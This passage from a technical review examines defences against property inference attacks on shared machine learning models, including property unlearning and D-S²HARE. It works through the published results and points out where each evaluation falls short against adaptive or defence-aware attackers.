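| Census | Predict whether a person earns over $50,000 | Whether men and women were equal in number or 2 to 1 | 99.3% | 0.2 points |
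| UTKFace | Recognise gender in face photographs | Whether the people were all white or all non-white | 99.8% | 0.8 points |

After unlearning, the attack model's output was close to 0.5 for the target models in all three experiments. The accuracy losses are averages, so a provider's own model could lose more. In that case, Stock and colleagues suggest retraining from scratch and trying again, since training is partly random.

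Two of these properties are much coarser than a default rate, because a training set of only noisy digits, or only photographs of white people, is visibly different. The sex ratio in the census data is the closest match to the bank's secret.

Stock and colleagues also tried hiding two properties in turn. They trained face classifiers either on white and mostly older people or on non-white and mostly younger people, then adjusted each classifier against one attack model for age and another for race. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.9 points when they hid age first and 1.7 points when they hid race first. After they hid age, the race attack model gave nearly even odds for many of the classifiers trained on non-white people, but it still correctly identified those trained on white people. Because age and race were correlated in these training sets, anyone who could still infer race could also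 infer the age group that the defence was meant to hide.

In 2022, Stock and colleagues reported that property unlearning had worked on all 16,000 models they tested and gave "maximum protection" with only a small drawback. But they evaluated each defended model with the same attack model that had guided its adjustment. The algorithm stops only when that attack model rates each answer as equally likely, so success on this test was almost guaranteed, whereas a real attacker would use their own attack model.

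### Fifteen rounds, then five new attackers

Stock and colleagues had retitled the paper *Lessons Learned* and changed its conclusion by the time it appeared at a conference in 2023. They now concluded that property unlearning protects against a specific attack model but not against property inference attacks in general.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 20 attack models for MNIST, all trained to detect noise in the training images. They adjusted each of 200 target models against 15 of the attack models in turn, in random order, and then tested it with the other five. They did this four times, holding back a different five each time, so that every attack model was held back once. The five held back were trained on different shadow models from the 15 used in the defence.

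After one round of unlearning, the new attackers could still infer the property of most target models. After about ten rounds, their average output had settled near 0.5, as it would if the defense had worked, but individual attackers differed widely. After all 15 rounds, most of them still clearly favored one answer. Some still gave the right answer with high confidence for most or all of the 200 models, while others now gave the wrong answer.

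A simplified calculation shows how the same adjustments can produce all of these outcomes. Suppose each attack model computes a score $a \cdot \theta$, where $a$ is a list of numbers with length 1 and a score of zero means it is undecided. Every attack model starts with a score of 1. The smallest change to $\theta$ that brings the score of attack model $a_1$ to zero also changes the score of any other attack model $b$, which becomes

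$$b \cdot \big(\theta - (a_1 \cdot \theta)\, a_1\big) = 1 - a_1 \cdot b.$$

The product $a_1 \cdot b$ measures how much the two attack models overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they depend on unrelated features of the parameters. With an overlap of 0.2, $b$ keeps 80% of its score.

Now suppose the provider repeats this with 15 attack models that all overlap each other by 0.2. Each correction is 20% smaller than the one before, and together they add up to 4.8. A new attack model that overlaps each of the 15 by 0.2 ends with a score of 0.04, which is close to zero and barely favors either answer. With overlaps of 0.1, its score would be $1 - 0.1 \times 4.8 = 0.52$ and its answer would still be right. With overlaps of 0.3, its score would be −0.45 and its answer would be wrong. The average of these three scores is also 0.04, although only one of them is near zero. Real attack models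 are not linear, so this example illustrates a possible mechanism and does not predict the results for MNIST.

The bank cannot choose which attack model it will face, so the average is the wrong measure of its protection. The attack models in this experiment had the same purpose and were trained the same way, yet they differed enough that some still worked after 15 rounds of defence. An attacker with a single attack model wouldn't know whether it was one of those. Stock and colleagues report the experiment only for MNIST, so it is still unclear how quickly the defence fails on tabular data like the bank's.

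An attacker may also be able to detect unlearning and identify the property it was meant to hide. The attack model was usually confident about undefended models, so an output very close to 0.5 could be a sign of unlearning. Stock and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022 but did not test it.

### Why other attack models still succeed

Stock and colleagues suspected that the property leaves traces throughout a model's parameters, and that different attack models use different traces. They used two existing tools to look for evidence of this.

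LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) ranks a model's inputs by importance by changing them and observing how the output responds. Stock and colleagues used it to compare two attack models that they had trained in the same way. The inputs were the 101,770 parameters of a single MNIST classifier. Some parameters were similarly important to both attack models, but many that mattered a lot to one mattered little to the other.

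This comparison involves only one target model, and LIME is not always reliable. Stock (2025), in *Challenges and Solutions for the Protection of Training Data*, therefore repeated it with integrated gradients, a method that computes importance directly from the attack model's weights. Stock ignored the parameters' positions and compared the overall spread of importance values in the first layer. The two attack models again differed, with an average importance of 0.61 for one and 0.40 for the other on a scale from 0 to 1.

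These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Before scaling, both sets of values cluster tightly around zero, and the scaled average mostly reflects where zero lies between the lowest and highest values, so a few extreme values can account for the gap. The spread also doesn't show which parameter has which value, so two attack models could rely on the same parameters and still produce different spreads. The experiment with 20 attack models supports the explanation better, because if they had all relied on the same traces, removing those traces to defeat one model would have stopped the rest.

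The other tool, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), draws a map of complicated data in which similar items appear close together. Stock and colleagues gave it the parameters of 2,000 shadow models for each data set, without labelling them by property. For MNIST and UTKFace, models with one value of the property appeared near the centre of the map, and models with the other value appeared further out. Guessing the property from a model's distance to the centre would be right 86.7% of the time for MNIST and 72% for UTKFace, compared with 50% for chance. This attack needs no attack model, but the attacker would still have to train enough models to draw the map and learn which group has which value.

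The census models did not separate on the map, although the attack model could tell them apart 99.3% of the time. A property can therefore be easy to infer even if it doesn't dominate the parameters the way it does in the image models. The bank's data are more like the census data, so the evidence that traces of a property are everywhere in the parameters is weakest for the kind of model the bank wants to share.

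Stock and colleagues conjecture from these results that completely removing a property from a finished model always badly damages the model's performance. They also tried altering the data before training, but recommend that future work focus on defences during training.

### Hiding the property from black-box attackers

A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which have fewer places where traces of a property of the training data can remain. Stock and colleagues designed their 2024 defence for this setting and applied it during the target model's training.

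They used face photographs from UTKFace again, and this time the secret was the proportion of people aged 60 or over. Their other data set, CIFAR-10, contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, and the secret was the proportion of animals. They trained at least 200 shadow models for each of nine proportions from 10% to 90%. The attack model estimated the proportion directly, and its queries did not have to come from the target's training data. The queries to the face classifier were 13,233 photographs from a different collection.

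During training, the provider regularly runs the same queries through its own model and passes the answers to the attack model. The provider then takes a step on the loss with the decoy value. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on steering the attack's estimate toward the decoy and less on the task. Stock and colleagues always used a decoy of 0.5. For real use, Stock suggests either a random decoy or one deliberately far from the true proportion. The second option would leak information, because the decoy would depend on the true proportion.

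They measured the attack with the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (P_j - \hat P_j)^2}{\sum_j (P_j - \bar P)^2},$$

where $P_j$ is the true proportion for target model $j$, $\hat P_j$ is the attack model's estimate and $\bar P$ is the average of the true proportions. Perfect estimates give 1, and always answering with the average gives 0. With $\lambda = 0.15$, $R^2$ fell from 0.63 to 0.07 for the face classifiers and from 0.64 to 0.07 for the picture classifiers. The nine proportions were equally common, so these figures can be converted into a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error). It rose from about 16 percentage points to 25. Always answering "50%" would give a typical error of 26 points, so the attack model had become almost useless.

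The defence appeared to have little effect on accuracy. The face classifiers averaged 86.19% without it, 86.60% at $\lambda = 0.15$ and 84.91% at $\lambda = 0.2$. The picture classifiers' accuracy was 67.46% without the defence and 67.33% at $\lambda = 0.25$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.15 to 0.25 gave almost no extra protection, lowering $R^2$ only from 0.069 to 0.067.

Stock and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy dropped by no more than 0.2 percentage points. That is true at $\lambda = 0.15$, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ the face classifiers lost 1.3 points. Each average covers 90 target models, ten for each of the nine proportions. The face classifiers gained 0.4 points at $\lambda = 0.15$, which may be chance, because there is no obvious reason why hiding people's ages should make a model better at recognising gender. If it is chance, a real loss of a few tenths of a point could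 also have gone unnoticed.

Stock and colleagues did not test the defence on tabular data. They attacked models trained on census records, with an $R^2$ of 0.72, but those models were random forests (collections of decision trees), which don't provide the gradients the defence needs. The bank could use the defence on a neural network, but would have no published result for data like its own. The attack was also least accurate for small proportions, and default rates are usually small. When 10% of the pictures showed animals, the average estimate for undefended models was 38%.

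### Does the protection carry over to other attackers?

In 2024, Stock and colleagues reported that defending a model against one black-box attack model also limits another with the same task "at the same rate", but they gave no figures. They argued that black-box attackers all depend on the model's answers and, unlike white-box attackers, cannot switch to another part of the model.

Stock published results the following year. For each data set, Stock trained five more attack models on the outputs of separate shadow models, then used them to attack five defended models for each proportion. The table compares these new attack models with the one used in the defence, at $\lambda = 0.15$. The typical errors are calculated from the $R^2$ values.

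| Data set | Attack model | $R^2$ without defence | $R^2$ with defence | Typical error without defence | Typical error with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Used in the defence | 0.63 | 0.07 | 16 points | 25 points |
| UTKFace | Five others | 0.58 | 0.30 | 17 points | 22 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Used in the defence | 0.64 | 0.07 | 15 points | 25 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Five others | 0.64 | 0.32 | 15 points | 21 points |

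The other attack models kept about half of their $R^2$, while the one used in the defence kept about a ninth. Stock still concludes that the defence generalises well. It did carry over better than property unlearning, since the other attack models' estimates became clearly worse on average. But it did not carry over "at the same rate", and a bank that tested its model only with its own attack model would greatly overestimate its protection.

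Even an $R^2$ of 0.30 may make the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose an attack model's estimates were perfect until the defence pulled them all towards 50%, so that a true 10% became 43.6% and a true 90% became 56.4%. $R^2$ would drop to 0.29, but the estimates would still be in the right order. Anyone who knew how much the defence had compressed them could stretch them back and recover every proportion. In Stock's results, however, the estimates for any one proportion were about as scattered with the defence as without it, so stretching them would magnify the errors too. The correlation between estimates and true proportions would show how much information was left, but Stock reports only $R^2$.

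The additional attack models also differed from the original only in which shadow models they had learned from. Stock describes no change to the queries, but a buyer can send any queries. The defence trains the target model to give misleading answers to one set of queries, so its answers to other queries may have changed less.

The biggest gap is that every attack model in these experiments was trained only on undefended shadow models. The results therefore don't show what an attacker could learn from defended models about how the defence changes their outputs. Stock names training attack models on defended models as the most straightforward next step. Stock and colleagues had also suggested retraining the attack model in every round of the target model's training, so that the provider no longer trains against a fixed attacker. Yang and colleagues do this in their defence.

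## How can the simulated attacker adapt as the model changes?

In D-S²HARE, a method by Yang and colleagues, the provider and a simulated attacker take turns. In each round, the provider adjusts the target model to mislead the attack model, and the attacker then refits the attack model to the adjusted target. Training new shadow models every round would take too long, so the attacker trains one set at the start. Between rounds, the attacker changes only how much each shadow model counts, giving more weight to those that resemble the current target.

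### Why similar shadow models should count for more

An ordinary attack model minimises its average error over the shadow models, but the attacker wants a low error on the target. The two errors can differ widely if the shadow models and the target come from different client populations.

Importance weighting is the usual correction for such a mismatch. It estimates a quantity for one distribution from samples of another (*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, 2018). Each sample's weight is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it.

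Suppose 80% of the shadow models come from banks with mostly young clients and 20% from banks with mostly older clients, while among the targets these shares are 20% and 80%. The attack model's average error is 0.1 on "young" models and 0.5 on "older" ones, so its overall average is 0.18 on the shadow models but 0.42 on the targets. To estimate the target error from the shadow models, each group is weighted by its share among the targets divided by its share among the shadow models. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for young models and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for older ones, and the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.42.

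The general argument has the same form. Let $p_S(F)$ be the density of model information among shadow models and $p_T(F)$ its density among targets. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell] = \int p_T(F)\,\ell\,dF = \int p_S(F)\,\frac{p_T(F)}{p_S(F)}\,\ell\,dF = \mathbb{E}_S\big[r(F)\,\ell\big], \qquad r(F) = \frac{p_T(F)}{p_S(F)},$$

where $\ell$ is the attack model's loss. An attacker who minimises the weighted loss on the shadow models therefore minimises the expected loss on the targets. The middle step works only if $p_S$ is positive wherever $p_T$ is, because no weight can make up for a kind of model that never occurs among the shadow models.

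### Estimating the weights from a single target

The attacker doesn't know $p_T$. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, by Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, shows how to estimate the ratio $r$ without estimating either density. The estimate is a sum of Gaussians centred on samples from the distribution of interest. Their heights are chosen to minimise the KL divergence between the distribution of interest and the reweighted distribution, while keeping the average weight at 1.

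A bank usually shares one model, so the attacker has one sample and one bump. The requirement that the weights average 1 then determines its height, and nothing remains to optimise. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are

$$w_i = \frac{K(F_i, F(\theta))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} K(F_j, F(\theta))}, \qquad K(a,b) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Yang and colleagues use $\sigma^2 = 0.75$. With three shadow models, the calculation looks like this:

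| Shadow model | Default rate | Squared distance to the target | $K$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.72 |
| B | 7% | 2 | 0.264 | 0.26 |
| C | 12% | 6 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The simplest attack model would output the same number for every input. Under squared error, the best number is the weighted average of the default rates, which is 4.9% here and would be 7.7% without weights. The attack model in D-S²HARE is a neural network that sorts default rates into bands, but the weights affect it in the same way, by making errors on nearby shadow models count more.

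Weighting also reduces the effective number of examples. By the common measure $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, these three are equivalent to 1.7 equally weighted examples. A smaller $\sigma$ would focus the attack model more closely on the target but effectively leave it with fewer examples to learn from.

Sugiyama and colleagues include a procedure for choosing the width from the data. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) takes a similar approach, using five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly sets some samples aside to test the estimate. An attacker with only one target can't do this because there is no other target to set aside. Yang and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to 0.75 for neural networks and 0.015 for logistic regression. Their sensitivity tests don't vary $\sigma^2$, so we don't know how this choice affects the results.

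Distance between parameter lists is also a doubtful measure of similarity. The lists (1, 3, 2, 5) and (2, 5, 1, 3) from the earlier two-neuron example describe the same function, but their squared distance is 10, which gives $K = 0.001$. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues put the parameters in a standard order before comparing them, sorting neurons by the sum of their weights, a technique from Ganju and colleagues. But if two neurons have nearly equal sums, a tiny change to the target can reverse their order and sharply increase the distance.

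Reweighting the shadow models has little effect on an attack model that already fits all of them, because if the loss is zero on each one, it is zero under any set of weights. In the black-box version of D-S²HARE, the attack model takes the answers to 1,000 queries as input, and its first layer has 32 neurons. That layer alone has at least 32,000 parameters, and there are only 500 shadow models to fit. How much the attack model responds to a new target may therefore depend on details such as when its training stops.

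### The loop

The full procedure for the bank is as follows.

1. Train the telemarketing model in the ordinary way.
2. Build 500 shadow models and record each one's model information and default rate.
3. Compute the weights $w_i$ for the current target and fit the attack model to the weighted shadow models.
4. Hold the attack model fixed and adjust $\theta$ to lower $L_T - \gamma L_P$, with $\gamma \approx 3.3$ by default.
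5. Recompute the weights from the new $F(\theta)$ and refit the attack model.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the target's parameters move by less than a threshold $\epsilon$ between rounds, or until the number of rounds reaches a limit $T$.

Refitting the attack model can expose traces of the property that a fixed attacker would miss. In the earlier example, the bank scrambled the sign of one weight, but the size of another still revealed the default rate. An attacker that refits may find that the sign no longer predicts the default rate among the most similar shadow models, and switch to an attack model that uses the size of the other weight. The bank then has to hide the information in that weight too.

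The stopping rule depends only on how far the parameters move, so the loop can stop while the attack model still guesses correctly, for instance because the bank cannot mislead it further without losing too much accuracy. The loop also stops after $T$ rounds, even if the parameters are still moving. In that case the bank shares a model adjusted against the previous attack model, not the latest one. Yang and colleagues prove that the loop converges under certain assumptions, such as a strongly convex attack loss, but they don't report $\epsilon$, $T$ or how often their runs reached the round limit.

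### Turning 100 trained shadow models into 500

Yang and colleagues save time by training only 100 of the 500 shadow models. They make four altered copies of the training set of each of these 100 "reference models" and estimate, without further training, what the model's parameters would have been if it had been trained on each copy. These estimates provide the other 400 shadow models.

Some alterations shuffle values within the default column, which leaves the default rate unchanged but breaks the column's links with other columns. Others replace values in the default column, which changes the rate. Either kind can also alter other columns. A budget $\delta$ of 1,000 limits how many entries may differ between a copy and the original.

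The estimate uses influence functions, a tool from statistics for measuring how much a fitted model depends on particular data points. Let $\theta_k$ minimise the average loss on $n$ records. Suppose an alteration replaces a set of records $Z$ with a set $Z'$. Instead of making the whole replacement at once, give it a small weight $\varepsilon$ and minimise

$$L(\theta) + \varepsilon\Big[\sum_{z' \in Z'} \ell(\theta; z') - \sum_{z \in Z} \ell(\theta; z)\Big].$$

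At the minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ shows how fast the minimum moves when $\varepsilon$ starts to grow. Because $L$ is an average, a full replacement corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1/n$. Extending the initial movement that far in a straight line gives

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\Big[\sum_{z' \in Z'} \nabla\ell(\theta_k; z') - \sum_{z \in Z} \nabla\ell(\theta_k; z)\Big],$$

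where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\theta_k$. The bracket is the push that the new records exert on the parameters, and $H^{-1}$ converts it into a distance. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, the parameters move less in that direction.

The linear approximation works well for small changes and poorly for large ones. For example, a logistic model with one parameter might fit only the overall share of buyers among 10,000 clients, 1,000 of whom bought. If 100 more clients become buyers, the true share is 11% and the approximation gives 11.05%. If 1,000 more become buyers, the true share is 20% but the approximation gives 25.2%.

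The formula also assumes a strictly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but the telemarketing model is a neural network, whose loss doesn't have that shape. Yang and colleagues take the update from *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021), which uses it to remove sensitive entries from trained models. Warnecke and colleagues prove guarantees for strongly convex losses and say they cannot give similar ones for deep networks, although the update worked well in their experiments.

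According to *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a neural network's final parameters can depend more on its random starting point than on the change in the data. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that influence functions in effect assume that retraining begins from the finished model. The four estimated models therefore share their reference model's random start, whereas a real target has its own. In white-box attacks, where the attack model reads the parameters, this makes the 500 shadow models closer to 100 groups of five related models than to 500 independent examples.

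### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested D-S²HARE on Bank Marketing, a public data set from a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns, where the task is to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit. They randomly assigned 25,000 of the 45,211 records to the provider and the rest to the attacker, and repeated this split 100 times. The provider trained the target, a neural network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, on 10,000 of its records and used the other 15,000 to simulate attacks. The attacker had to infer whether the default rate was above or below 5%.

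This is a fairer test than Stock and colleagues' first test of property unlearning, because the evaluation attacker has separate records and doesn't reuse the provider's attack model. The table compares the full method with two reduced versions, all tested against the responsive attack. One reduced version simulates a conventional attacker that ignores the target, and the other trains every shadow model from scratch.

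| Version | Attack success, white-box | Attack success, black-box | Accuracy, white-box | Accuracy, black-box | Time, white-box | Time, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full D-S²HARE | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 142 s | 259 s |
| Conventional attacker | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 136 s | 232 s |
| All shadow models trained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.890 | 0.893 | 544 s | 650 s |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the responsive attacker matters because replacing it raised attack success by 0.05 and 0.09. They also repeated the test with three bands of default rate, with the share of clients who have a housing loan as the secret, with two conventional attacks, and with logistic regression as the target. They report in plots that D-S²HARE gave the best combination of protection and accuracy each time.

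The time savings come almost entirely from the influence-function shortcut. The earlier defence by Stock and colleagues, which uses a fixed attacker and trains every shadow model, took 566.31 seconds in the white-box setting, compared with 141.86 for D-S²HARE. Making the attacker responsive added only about 6 seconds.

Yang and colleagues also report a 95% time saving over a version of Stock and colleagues' defence to which they had added the responsive attacker. That version took 2,642 seconds, almost five times as long as the 544 seconds for D-S²HARE without the shortcut, which it should closely resemble by its description. They don't explain the difference, but that version may have retrained the shadow models in every round. The shortcut alone saves 74%.

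The shortcut may not be worth using for a network this small, because it saves the bank less than seven minutes per model and protection seems to improve with more trained shadow models. With the total fixed at 500, white-box attack success fell from 0.60 with 50 trained models to 0.55 with 100, 0.51 with 200 and 0.50 with 400. The black-box rate fell only from 0.53 to 0.50. The shortcut would save more time on a larger network, but influence estimates have no guarantee there either.

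### How much can these numbers show?

With 100 target models, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100} = 0.05$. The white-box result of 0.55 is one standard error above chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.65. If the rows of the table were independent, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.07. The apparent benefit of the responsive attacker would then be 0.7 standard errors in the white-box setting and 1.3 in the black-box setting. Both differences are in the same direction, but each could easily be due to chance.

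The versions probably used the same 100 splits. If so, comparing them split by split could be more precise, but Yang and colleagues report only averages. The splits also overlap because they all come from one file. Two random training sets of 10,000 records share about 2,200 records, so 100 splits contain less information than 100 separate banks would.

The 5% threshold is a bigger problem, because simple random splits will practically never produce a target above it. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* page describes the file of 45,211 records, and YData (2024), a data-profiling company, counted only 815 clients in default, or 1.8%. Even if a provider's 25,000 records included all 815, its default rate would be 3.3%. A random training set of 10,000 records would contain about 180 defaulters, give or take a dozen, but would need 500 to reach 5%.

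The other tests have the same problem. In the three-band test, the top band runs from 10% to 15%, but a training set of 10,000 records would need at least 1,000 defaulters to reach it, more than the whole file contains. In the housing loan test, the attacker must say whether more than half the clients have one. The share in the whole file is 55.6%, so virtually every random training set of that size will be above 50%.

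Yang and colleagues don't explain how they obtained targets on both sides of these thresholds. If every target had a default rate below 5%, an attacker who always answered "below 5%" would be right every time without looking at the model. A success rate of 0.55 would then mean the attack model was often wrong about a question whose answer never changed. Nobody could compute the attacker's advantage either, because it compares guesses across two values of the property.

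If they created high-default targets by selecting or altering records, one half may be the right baseline, but the results would then depend on how they did it. For example, marking random clients as defaulters raises the default rate without the lower balances and additional loans that might accompany it at a real bank. A real high-default bank might therefore be easier or harder to recognise than these artificial targets.

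The threshold may also explain an odd pattern in the tests of the budget $\delta$. The last column below shows the highest default rate an altered copy could reach if the original had 10,000 records and a default rate of 1.8%.

| Budget $\delta$ | Attack success, white-box | Attack success, black-box | Highest default rate after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 2.8% |
| 200 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 3.8% |
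| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 11.8% |
| 1,500 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 16.8% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the weak protection at small budgets to copies that are nearly identical to the originals, and at large budgets to errors in the influence estimates. The second explanation fits the formula's behaviour. A simpler explanation for small budgets may be that the simulated attacker had no examples of the high-default class, because no copy could cross 5% with a budget of 100 or 200 if the originals had ordinary default rates. This is a guess, since Yang and colleagues don't give the size or default rates of the original sets.

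An accuracy near 0.90 is also only slightly better than that of a model that always predicts "no", which is right 88.3% of the time because 88.3% of clients in the UCI file did not take out a deposit. Such a model would be useless for choosing whom to call, and its answers would reveal nothing about the default rate. D-S²HARE's accuracy of 0.897 is 1.4 percentage points above this baseline, and the white-box version with all shadow models trained, at 0.890, is 0.7 points above it.

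Good models are only slightly more accurate than one that always predicts the negative class. On a newer version of the data with 41,188 records, 88.7% of them negative, *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports accuracies between 90.9% and 91.9% for four standard models, a gain of about three points at most. A customer could judge much better whether the defended model is still worth paying for by looking at the share of actual buyers it finds, or at how well it ranks clients by their likelihood of buying.

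Default status is also an unusually easy property to separate from this task. YData reports that its association with taking out a deposit is 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.139 for having a housing loan. A model can ignore a column that barely helps its predictions, so hiding a property that is central to the task could reduce accuracy more.

### The attacker reweights only undefended models

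The main gap in D-S²HARE is that the attacker trains the shadow models, or estimates their parameters, before the loop begins and applies no defence to them. The bank then moves its target model away from the one ordinary training produced. Reweighting can pick out the undefended models most similar to the defended target, but their default rates may be quite different from the bank's.

In the example with three shadow models, suppose the bank's true default rate is 4% and its target model starts closest to A. The bank adjusts the target until its squared distances to A, B and C are 6, 2 and 0.5. The weights become 0.02, 0.26 and 0.72, and the weighted average rises from 4.9% to 10.5%. The attacker has responded to the change, but the estimate is now much worse. Someone who knew that the defence moves 4% models to this region could correctly infer the 4% rate from the same parameters.

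The derivation of the weights excludes this case by assuming that the same model information indicates the same default rate whether it comes from a shadow model or a target. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) treat a change in the relation between inputs and labels as a separate kind of shift, and use weights that depend on both the input and the label. The attacker cannot compute such weights for the bank's model, because its label is the secret default rate.

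The derivation also requires the shadow models to cover every region where a target might be. Fang and colleagues prove that if the shadow models miss a region, the weighted loss is always lower than the true loss, because it omits that region. Suppose 60% of defended targets lie among the shadow models, where the attack model's average loss is 0.2, and 40% lie elsewhere, where its average loss is 2. The true average loss is 0.92, but even with perfect weights the weighted loss would be 0.12. A bank that used the weighted loss to judge its simulated attacker would think the attacker much stronger than it was.

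Random variation in training might give every parameter list some tiny probability, in which case the shadow distribution would formally cover them all. This wouldn't help with only 500 shadow models, because there might be none near the target.

The weights don't show whether the target is far from every shadow model, because they always add up to 1 and their relative sizes depend only on the differences between squared distances. If the three squared distances were 50, 51.5 and 55.5 instead of 0.5, 2 and 6, the weights would still be 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. The attacker would treat A as a close match even though all three models were far away. Yang and colleagues don't report how far their defended targets were from the nearest shadow models, which would have shown whether this happened.

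An average success rate near one half is also inconclusive, because an attack model that was confidently right about half of the targets and confidently wrong about the rest would have the same average.

Fang and colleagues fix the coverage problem by collecting some labelled examples from the uncovered region and training on them directly. For property inference, the equivalent examples would be shadow models that have known default rates and have gone through the defence. An attacker who knows the defence method can produce these.

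## Does the protection survive an attacker who knows the defence?

An attacker needs little secret knowledge to run the defence. Researchers publish their algorithms, and a buyer who downloads the model can see its architecture. Yang and colleagues note that even black-box attackers can often work out the architecture. The leakage weight is harder to learn but easy to guess. Yang and colleagues tried only four values of their $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 0.7, and an attacker could prepare for all four.

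A defence-aware attacker would proceed as follows.

1. Draw training sets with known default rates from the auxiliary data, as in an ordinary attack.
2. Train a model on each set and put it through the whole defence, including the defence's own simulated attacker, with the bank's leakage weight.
3. Pair each defended model's information with its default rate, and train a new attack model on the pairs.
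4. Apply the new attack model to the bank's model.

An attack that uses defended shadow models takes longer than an ordinary one, but not prohibitively long. One white-box run of D-S²HARE took 142 seconds, so 500 defended shadow models would take about 20 hours on one machine.

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, recommended this test for defences against membership inference. They argued that the attacker must be able to adapt to the finished defence, because a perfect score against attackers who ignore the defence doesn't show that it works. Yang and colleagues cite this paper when arguing that real attackers adjust to a target's defences, but they did not run the test themselves.

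### How a neutral score can leave a new trace

Suppose the telemarketing model has two parameters, and its predictions depend only on their sum. Ordinary training gives $\theta_1 = 1$ when the default rate is 10% and $\theta_1 = 3$ when it is 20%, while $\theta_2$ is 5 in both cases. The simulated attacker computes the score $\theta_1 - 2$. It guesses 10% if the score is negative and 20% if the score is positive, and it is undecided if the score is zero.

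The bank moves $\theta_1$ to 2 to make the score zero. It must also preserve the sum to keep its predictions accurate, so it moves $\theta_2$ by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Default rate | $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ before | Score before | $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | (1, 5) | −1 | (2, 4) | 0 |
| 20% | (3, 5) | +1 | (2, 6) | 0 |

The simulated attacker can no longer distinguish the two models, but $\theta_2$ now reveals the default rate. Someone who trained an attack model on undefended shadow models would have no reason to look at $\theta_2$, because it was 5 in all of them, and reweighting those models wouldn't help. But an attacker who knows the defence would see the pattern after applying the defence to a handful of shadow models.

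The trace appears because the size and direction of the adjustment depend on where the model started, which depends on $P$. A neutral score fixes only one combination of the parameters, and a real network has thousands of others. To hide the default rate from every attacker, the defence would have to make the whole distribution of $F(\theta)$ the same for banks with a 10% rate as for those with a 20% rate.

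The bank could add defended shadow models to its own training loop. But that would be a new defence, and an attacker who knew about it would run it too, so the bank has to test the version it intends to use.

### Older evidence from related privacy games

Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers attacked models that others had declared safe or that they themselves had protected. The experiments are old and none involved inferring a statistic of a training set, but most of the defences used the same kind of objective as the bank's.

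Song and Mittal retested Nasr and colleagues' defence against membership inference, using attacks without neural networks. One attack predicts that a record was in the training set if the classifier's confidence in the record's correct label exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each label using shadow models.

| Data | Classifier | Test accuracy | Original attack | Best simple attack |
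|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Undefended | 80.9% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Shopping | Defended | 76.6% | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Shopping | Undefended, stopped early | 76.4% | not tested | 59.2% |
| Hospital | Undefended | 52.3% | 63.0% | 67.8% |
| Hospital | Defended | 46.4% | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| Hospital | Undefended, stopped early | 47.9% | not tested | 59.5% |

Simple attacks still reached 59% against the defence, which had seemed to bring the attack close to the 50% expected from guessing. Stopping ordinary training early, at about the same test accuracy, gave similar protection without a simulated attacker.

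Most of the rise from 51.6% on the defended shopping classifier came from trying a different kind of attack rather than from knowing the defence. An even simpler attack, which guesses "member" whenever the classifier labels a record correctly, reached 58.1% on that classifier without shadow models.

Song and Mittal also retested MemGuard, a defence that adds noise to a classifier's outputs until an attack model can only guess. Its inventors had reported attack accuracies of about 50%, but Song and Mittal reached 69.1% on location data and 74.2% on hospital data. An attack that only checks whether the predicted label is correct worked exactly as well with MemGuard as without it, because the noise never changes the label.

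Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to support a sentiment classifier for tweets while hiding the writers' race. During training, a simulated attacker tried to infer race from the encoder's output. The race labels came from an existing data set, whose creators had estimated them from the writers' locations and words. After 50 passes through the data, the simulated attacker was right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the defence. Without the defence, an attacker was right 64.5% of the time.

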